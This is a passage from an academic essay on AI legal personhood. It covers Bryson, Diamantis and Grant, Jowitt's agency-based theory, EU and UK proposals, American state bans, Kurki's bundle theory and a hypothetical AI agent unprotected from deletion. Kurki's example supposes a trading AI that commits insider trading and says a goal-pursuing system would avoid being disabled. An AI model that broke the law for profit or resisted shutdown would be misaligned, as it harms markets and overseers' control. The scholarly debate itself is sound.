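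### Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's case against AI personhood

In 2017 Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against making AI systems legal persons. They hold that legal personality is a useful fiction, and that a legal system treats something as though it were a person when doing so serves the system's purposes. In 1930, for example, a group of states set up the Bank for International Settlements by treaty as both a company with shares and a person in international law.

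They also hold that legal personality is divisible, because a legal system can grant an entity some rights and duties and withhold others. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way when it advised that the United Nations could bring claims against states without being a state itself. They argue that a legislature considering legal personality for robots should ask which rights and duties would serve the people the law already protects.

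They conclude that robots should not be made legal persons at all. Rights and duties on paper may achieve little in practice, and past experiments have produced some legal persons that owed money but had none, and others that had money but could not be held accountable. They think the difficulty of holding an electronic person to account outweighs the doubtful moral benefits. The title of Bryson's *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026) makes clear that she has not changed her mind.

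Jowitt replies that their definition of a legal person is too narrow. It takes two conditions from the legal scholar S. M. Solaiman: a legal person must be able to know and exercise its rights, and must be subject to the sanctions that the law ordinarily applies to humans. Newborns and rivers meet neither condition, yet the law can recognize both as persons. Jowitt's article on novel beings cites New Zealand's Whanganui River statute and the English rule that children under ten cannot commit crimes, which raise the same problem for Solaiman's conditions.

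This criticism is fair but limited. Bryson and her co-authors also use a broader definition, on which a legal person is any subject of rights and duties, and they themselves discuss the Whanganui. They never denied that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person.

Jowitt could draw a better reply from their own reasoning. They weigh costs and benefits only where there is no compelling moral necessity, and they condemn legal systems that denied personality to real people for odious ends. So they accept that some beings have a claim on the law that does not depend on convenience. If an AI system were an agent and Gewirth were right, it would have such a claim. Alexander and Simon's distinction between two kinds of legal person supports this reply. States create companies and may dissolve them, but a state that registers a birth recognises a natural person who already exists, so "fiction"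 describes only the company well.

Bryson and her co-authors also doubt that anyone should design machines that could qualify. Jowitt's argument doesn't address this, since it concerns what the law owes an agent, not whether anyone should make one.

### Proposals in Europe and the UK

Jowitt's 2020 paper ends by assessing proposals then before the UK and EU legislatures. He asks whether they are compatible with recognising every agent, whatever its origin, and whether they are "future-proofed" for an AI system that later meets the threshold.

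The leading European text of the period was the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on "electronic persons", a non-binding request that the European Commission consider that status. The idea would only partly meet Jowitt's standard. It opened a route to legal personality for non-human beings, but it selected robots for their sophistication and autonomous decisions, neither of which amounts to agency in his sense. The status it described consisted of responsibility for damage, so a robot that was an agent could have been held liable without having any right to freedom or well-being.

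A British House of Lords committee reported on AI in April 2018. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018), the committee's main recommendation was that nobody should give AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. It also asked the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. These recommendations don't conflict with Jowitt's standard, because human agents have no general right to hurt people either. But they do little to prepare the law for an AI agent, because they would give it no way to claim rights.

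The European Commission refused the Parliament's request, as Lawyer Monthly reported, and the Parliament itself later turned against the idea of legal personality for AI systems. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, which criticises this change, describes three later resolutions that all firmly reject the idea.

The British discussion has moved slowly in the other direction. In the summer of 2025 the Law Commission published a discussion paper that raised legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical" option, though New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the paper made no specific proposals for reform. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission thought it unclear whether any existing system was advanced enough. The commission's reasons for granting personality were practical ones: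 filling gaps in liability, encouraging innovation and giving AI systems an incentive to avoid liability. Its reasons against were also practical, including the danger that developers would use AI systems as "liability shields". The commission came closer to Jowitt's concerns when it listed features that theorists have suggested as thresholds, including autonomy, awareness and intentionality.

Jowitt also gave evidence on a British bill to confirm that digital assets are a distinct form of property, as described in Newcastle Law School's *Digital Assets* (2025). He warned that the bill could have unintended consequences for whether algorithms can count as inventors. Property cannot take part in a legal system as persons do, so a statute about ownership might affect the status of AI systems without mentioning personhood.

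### American bans

Several American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Alexander and Caviola (2026) count bills in 12 states since 2022 and four laws by September 2026, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho passed the first in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The law's sponsors were mainly worried about rights for nature and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls such laws a backlash against the movements for those rights and expects more of them.

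More recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin specifically target AI. They declare that AI systems are "non-sentient entities" and bar them from activities such as marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, appeals to the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. He told reporters that if a donkey could speak, "that does not make the donkey a human". In Naffine's terms this is a religionist argument, and evidence of agency could not change its conclusion.

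Alexander and Caviola think the bans are premature, although they agree that today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons. The bans change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising an AI system as a person in future.

### Is Idaho's ban valid law?

Idaho's statute denies legal personhood to environmental entities, inanimate objects, animals and AI systems. Most of this is consistent with Jowitt's account. Rocks and rivers are not agents, and in his 2026 article he leaves the status of such "penumbral" persons to the discretion of officials. Whether his account allows the exclusion of animals depends on whether any of them are agents.

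Jowitt's argument applies to the ban on AI because Idaho denies AI systems the ability to bear any rights. If no existing AI system is an agent, however, the ban wrongs nobody, so on Jowitt's premises it seems to be valid law now. It would cease to be valid for a particular AI system when that system became an agent, even without repeal, and the rest of the statute would stand.

The ban excludes every possible AI system, including agents, so one could object that it is already invalid. A law that denied rights to all visitors from other planets would be objectionable before any arrived. But Jowitt ties a law's validity to the reasons people have to comply with it, and no one has yet had to comply with the ban to an agent's detriment. His demand that laws be future-proofed is better understood as advice to legislators to correct the fault in advance.

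The test would be hardest to apply when nobody could tell whether an AI system was an agent. Jowitt's exception for reasonable doubt would then favour Idaho, but Beyleveld and Pattinson's precautionary argument could remove that defence. Under that argument, if a system clearly behaved like an agent, the PGC would require people to treat it as one despite doubts about its inner life. The ban would then be invalid for that system even if it had no mind. If it was unclear whether the system behaved like an agent, which is probably the position in late 2026, the ban would survive.

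The Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin bills try to remove the doubt by declaring AI systems non-sentient. A legislature can decide the legal consequences of sentience, but declaring a system non-sentient doesn't make it so. A judge who accepted Jowitt's theory would still have to hear evidence about whether the system was an agent.

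## Whether personhood grounded in agency can be split into a bundle

Suppose a judge accepts Jowitt's theory and finds that an AI system is an agent. The system must then be a legal person, but the judge still has to decide which rights and duties it has. On Visa Kurki's bundle theory, a legislature can give an entity the rights and duties of a person a few at a time. So the judge needs to know whether a being that must be a legal person must also have all of them.

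### The Orthodox View and the bundle

Kurki, a legal philosopher at Helsinki, developed his theory against what he calls the Orthodox View, that a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, or can hold them. Lawyers disagree about the details. The court in *Lavery* required both rights and duties, which Kurki points out in *Legal Personhood* would exclude infants. Others require only one or the other, and continental European lawyers usually speak of a capacity for rights.

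Kurki's main objection to the Orthodox View is that it implies that animals are legal persons and that slaves were too, though almost nobody classes them as such. On the "interest theory", someone has a right when another's duty serves their interests, so animals have rights wherever the law forbids cruelty to them. On the "will theory", a right-holder controls another's duty, as a creditor can demand payment or forgive the debt. American slaves could appeal against criminal convictions, which counts as a right even on the will theory. Raffael Fasel tries to save the Orthodox View by counting only fundamental rights, but he thereby concedes that some rights matter more to personhood than others.

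Kurki compares legal personhood to ownership, which lawyers also analyse as a bundle. The "passive" elements are those a newborn has, such as protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the ability to own property, freedom from being owned, and standing to sue through a representative. The "active" elements are the power to make contracts and other legal decisions for oneself, and liability for crimes and other wrongs. No single element is essential, and an entity can be a person for limited purposes. It can also be neither a person nor a thing, like the medieval outlaw, who had no rights but could not be owned.

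Kurki is still not a legalist, because he thinks a legal person must be something for which events can be good or bad. On his view, no legislature could turn a particular sip of coffee into a legal person.

### Value, responsibility and commerce

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki 2019) applies the theory to AI in three contexts, one of which is "ultimate value", or whether an AI system matters for its own sake. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids cruelty to household robots because people think the robots feel pain. If the robots did have ultimate value, the act would give them rights but would not make them legal persons, just as similar laws do not make dogs legal persons. The robots would probably become legal persons if the law no longer allowed anyone to own them and treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

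In the context of responsibility, Kurki describes a share-trading AI system that commits insider trading because the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Punishing it could make sense even if it had no free will in any deep sense. A system that pursues goals would avoid being disabled, because it could not then achieve them. Fines would work only if it owned property. But the law could also impose liability on the system and give it nothing in return, as American law did with slaves.

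Kurki concentrates on commerce. A bank's trading software is a tool, because every trade is the bank's. If the bank let the software run a subsidiary company, Kurki would compare the arrangement to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could manage and trade with but that the master could take back at will. He would call the software a legal person only if its control of the subsidiary became irrevocable. The American lawyer Shawn Bayern has described a way to do this. The founder of a company hands all its decisions to an algorithm and then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Kurki does not vouch for Bayern's reading of company law, but he agrees that the algorithm would be a legal person, even if it had no ultimate value.

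Kurki says he is providing a framework for the debate, not taking a side. But his framework shows that a legislature could make an AI system liable for its wrongs, or let it trade, without deciding that the system matters for its own sake.

### Partial legal capacity

Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, examines another scholar's proposal to give AI systems *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, a German status whose holder has only the capacities that particular rules confer. German courts have applied it to the unborn and to companies still being formed. Romanian law similarly lets a company that is still being formed perform the legal acts needed to set it up.

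Under the proposal, an AI system would start with no legal capacities, and lawmakers would add those its function justified. A system that buys supplies for a hospital might get the power to make contracts. Lawmakers would not have to explain why it lacked constitutional rights, as they might if it started as a full person and they had to justify each right they removed. To prevent abuse, Mocanu suggests public registers of what each system is for. She argues that the proposal makes sense only if personhood is something like a bundle, though she prefers to call it a "gradient", because it matters which rights an entity has and not just how many.

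Partial legal capacity splits the legal consequences of personhood. Splitting the ground of personhood, which for Jowitt is agency, would mean saying that a being can be partly an agent and so have part of an agent's claim. Someone who bases personhood on agency could accept either kind of splitting without the other.

### Can a being be half an agent?

One reason not to split agency-based personhood into a bundle is that a being either acts for its own purposes or does not. Beyleveld and Pattinson make this point about the generic rights, and applying it to legal personhood is a reconstruction.

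Gewirth himself allowed rights to come in degrees. His "principle of proportionality" holds that if *x* units of a quality justify *x* units of a right, then *y* units justify *y* units. A being with only part of the capacity needed for agency therefore has the same proportion of the generic rights. Anything with enough capacity to be an agent has all of them, and cleverer agents have no extra rights. *Challenging the principle of proportionality* (2016) attributes to him the further claim that a minimal capacity for agency justifies at least a prima facie right not to be killed.

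In *The moral status of the human embryo and fetus*, Beyleveld replies that the share of the generic rights is zero for every value below 1, because a being that falls short of agency cannot waive them. A right may depend on a quality without increasing in proportion to it, just as a candidate with half the votes needed to win a seat does not get half the seat. Gewirth could offer such beings protections that nobody can waive, but Beyleveld objects that these would be a different kind of right, and that a principle about amounts cannot turn one kind into another.

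Beyleveld's position seems stronger, since agents claim the generic rights only as means to their own ends, but adopting it changes less in practice than one might expect. Under his duty of precaution, protection still rises with how closely a being resembles an agent, because a closer resemblance is stronger evidence of agency, which itself does not come in degrees. He expects the results to match Gewirth's, at least in principle.

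Neither version gives a legislature grounds to grant an AI agent fewer rights than a human agent. Gewirth's sliding scale applies only below the threshold of agency, and both philosophers require the generic rights in full for any being above it.

### Do the generic rights stand together?

A more promising objection is that an agent's rights form a set, because each protects something without which the agent cannot act or cannot expect to succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* compares a person without freedom to a slave, and a being without life is not an agent. Every right in the set rests on the same fact, that the being is an agent, so a legislator who accepts this fact as the ground for one right cannot reject it as the ground for another. This objection is also a reconstruction from Gewirth's premises, and he did not make it against the bundle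 theory himself.

The bundle theory leaves open why lawyers group particular rights together. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, describe legal personality as a link between certain facts, such as being born human, and a bundle of rights and obligations. They add that the link does not itself explain the grouping, and they look for the "background reasons". Gewirth's ethics provides one, which is that an agent needs those rights.

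An agent could claim most of the passive elements of Kurki's bundle and a good part of the active ones. Protection of life belongs to the most basic level of well-being. Freedom rules out being owned, and Beyleveld says explicitly that nobody may own an agent. Gewirth's next level covers losses that reduce an agent's ability to act, such as those from theft and broken promises, which suggests some right to hold property and rely on contracts. These protections would be of little use without some way to enforce them in court.

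But a law may restrict a less basic right in the set to protect a more basic one. The same right can also require different things for different agents. An AI system does not need food, but it cannot run without power and hardware. A law that secured those would be applying the right to life, not splitting it. Some legal rights are also not generic rights. For example, the derivation does not obviously entitle an agent to hold a patent. The objection is therefore strong against a law that withholds the right to life or freedom from an agent, but weak against one that withholds only other rights.

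### Recognising a person or assembling one

Jowitt says legislators have a duty to recognise certain persons. If they are already persons before the law recognises them, it seems odd for the legislature to choose which parts of personhood they get.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, come closest to stating this objection. They call persons that the law creates "fictional" and persons it only recognises "non-fictional", and they treat the categories as mutually exclusive. A recognised human being has a "legal identity", which under international law and in most countries automatically brings basic rights, including the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery. They think some future AI systems may fit the category of persons better than that of objects. People may want to marry companion robots or leave them money, and the law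 allows neither with an object.

They are persuasive about basic rights but would be wrong to extend the point to everything in the bundle. An infant is a non-fictional person but cannot make a binding contract alone, and courts appoint guardians for some adults. Legal systems already recognise people as full persons and then vary much of what they can legally do.

Jowitt's own argument gives the objection less support than the word "recognise" suggests. Jowitt holds that agents are owed rights, and requires personhood only as a means to those rights in a legal system that makes them depend on it. *A constitutivist account of legal personhood and nonhuman rights* describes personality as a prerequisite for rights on the orthodox account. If Kurki is right, that account is often false. A parliament can protect a being by making it a crime to kill that being, without first declaring that the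 being can hold rights.

Splitting personhood into a bundle would not defeat Jowitt's argument, but he would have to make it separately for each right. An agent could demand each element of the bundle that it needed to enforce its generic rights, whether or not anyone called it a person. A legislature could therefore grant the elements separately, as long as it granted all those the agent was owed.

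Jowitt gives legislators much more freedom over other beings. His 2026 article separates "core" legal persons, whom the constitutivist considers moral patients and whom legislators must recognise, from "penumbral" ones, whom officials may choose whether to recognise. If officials may refuse to recognise a river, they can presumably also give it only two rights. The core is harder to interpret. Beyleveld's precautionary duties cover beings that only partly behave like agents. If those duties make such beings moral patients in Jowitt's sense, the core includes beings without generic rights, and recognising them would have to mean giving them only something like Kurki's passive elements.

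Jowitt also accepts split personhood for machines in "Can a machine be a person?" (Middle Templar, 2024), an article he wrote with Sir Colin Birss. Birss was one of the Court of Appeal judges in the case of DABUS, an AI system that its creator wanted to name as an inventor. The court held that only a human being could be an inventor under the Patents Act. Jowitt and Birss agree that neither DABUS nor the law is "there yet", but they say a future machine might hold specific rights that it could transfer to someone else, without any other rights or duties of a person. They would accept this even if it amounted to a limited form of legal personality.

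This shows that Jowitt does not think legal personhood must be all or nothing, but it leaves open whether he would divide an agent's personhood. He and Birss do not limit their remark to machines that fall short of agency, but their example is a right to a patent, and an agent could still act without that right. The remark fits most easily with his other work if the machine is a penumbral person, or an agent whose generic rights the law protects in some other way.

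### Partial status as a tool of subordination

Governments have often used partial personhood to oppress people, and American slavery was only one case. Mocanu reports that partial legal capacity, which jurists defined in the 1930s, was soon used to disenfranchise Jews in Germany. Married women in England lost much of their separate legal existence to their husbands. Jowitt and Birss add that the court gave this as one reason for excluding Gwyneth Bebb from the solicitors' profession, since a future husband might have been bound by contracts she had made before the wedding. Bebb was still a legal person with other rights, such as protection from crime.

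These writers recount the history, but none uses it to argue that an agency-based theorist must reject splitting personhood. Mocanu mentions the Nazi abuse, then treats partial capacity as a possible solution for AI. Jowitt and Birss use Bebb's case to show that personhood can attach to limited, specific rights.

The history shows that partial status is dangerous for beings who are owed full status. It is no objection to partial status for the half-formed company, because limiting the company's powers does not wrong it. With AI, a legislature may not know which kind of case it faces. The German-inspired proposal would give AI systems capacities suited to their role as "sophisticated servants". Lawmakers who followed that rule would have a reason to let a system sign contracts, because that helps its users, but might never have a reason to protect the system from those users. The scheme also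 includes nothing that would prompt anyone to notice if the system later became an agent.

### An agent that can own property but has no protection from deletion

Suppose an AI system is an agent, and a statute lets it own property and make contracts in its own name but does not protect it from deletion. None of the theorists discusses such a statute, so we have to infer their views on it from their premises.

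A legalist would say that the system is a legal person because it has rights, and that the legislature has made no mistake about what the system is. For Kelsen, the person would simply be the property and contract rights. A legalist might still think the statute cruel, or badly drafted, since anyone who owed the system money could escape the debt by deleting the system, unless the statute named an heir.

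Kurki imagines a human version of the case: Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may kill without consequences. He finds it "somewhat strange" to call her a legal person. He would probably say that the AI system was a person for commercial purposes but lacked a central element of the bundle. If someone still owned the system and could take its property back, it would be closer to the slave with a *peculium*. Kurki can use his theory to describe the gap precisely, but to condemn it he would also need to judge that the system has ultimate value.

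For Jowitt, the statute exposes a weakness in the demand that agents be recognised as legal persons, because on the Orthodox View this agent already is one. Its complaint has to be about the missing right to life. A clause expressly allowing anyone to delete the system against its will would contradict the PGC and so, on Jowitt's premises, would not be valid law. The clauses on property and contract could still stand. A clause allowing deletion with the system's free consent might be valid, since agents can waive their rights.

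If the statute had no provision on deletion, Jowitt's theory would help the system less. A judge can refuse to apply an invalid rule, but doing so does not create a law of homicide for machines. The judge would have to extend an existing protection to cover the system or wait for the legislature to act. Jowitt's claim about invalid law is therefore more useful against statutes that remove rights than against those that never grant them.

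Alexander and colleagues would probably object that the legislature had put the system in the wrong category. A company has roughly these rights, property and contract without a right to life, and a state may dissolve it. If the system is a non-fictional person, a company's rights are not enough for it.

Finnis would have no such objection, because the persons in his account are human. He could accept the statute as a convenient device and see no more wrong in deleting the AI system than in winding up a company. But he also holds that "law is for the sake of persons", and that courts should start from a realistic account of who is a person. In a passage that Kurki quotes, he criticises American judges for denying constitutional personhood to black people and the unborn while granting it to corporations. He would probably object far more to a legal system that let a machine own property but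 refused to recognise an unborn child.
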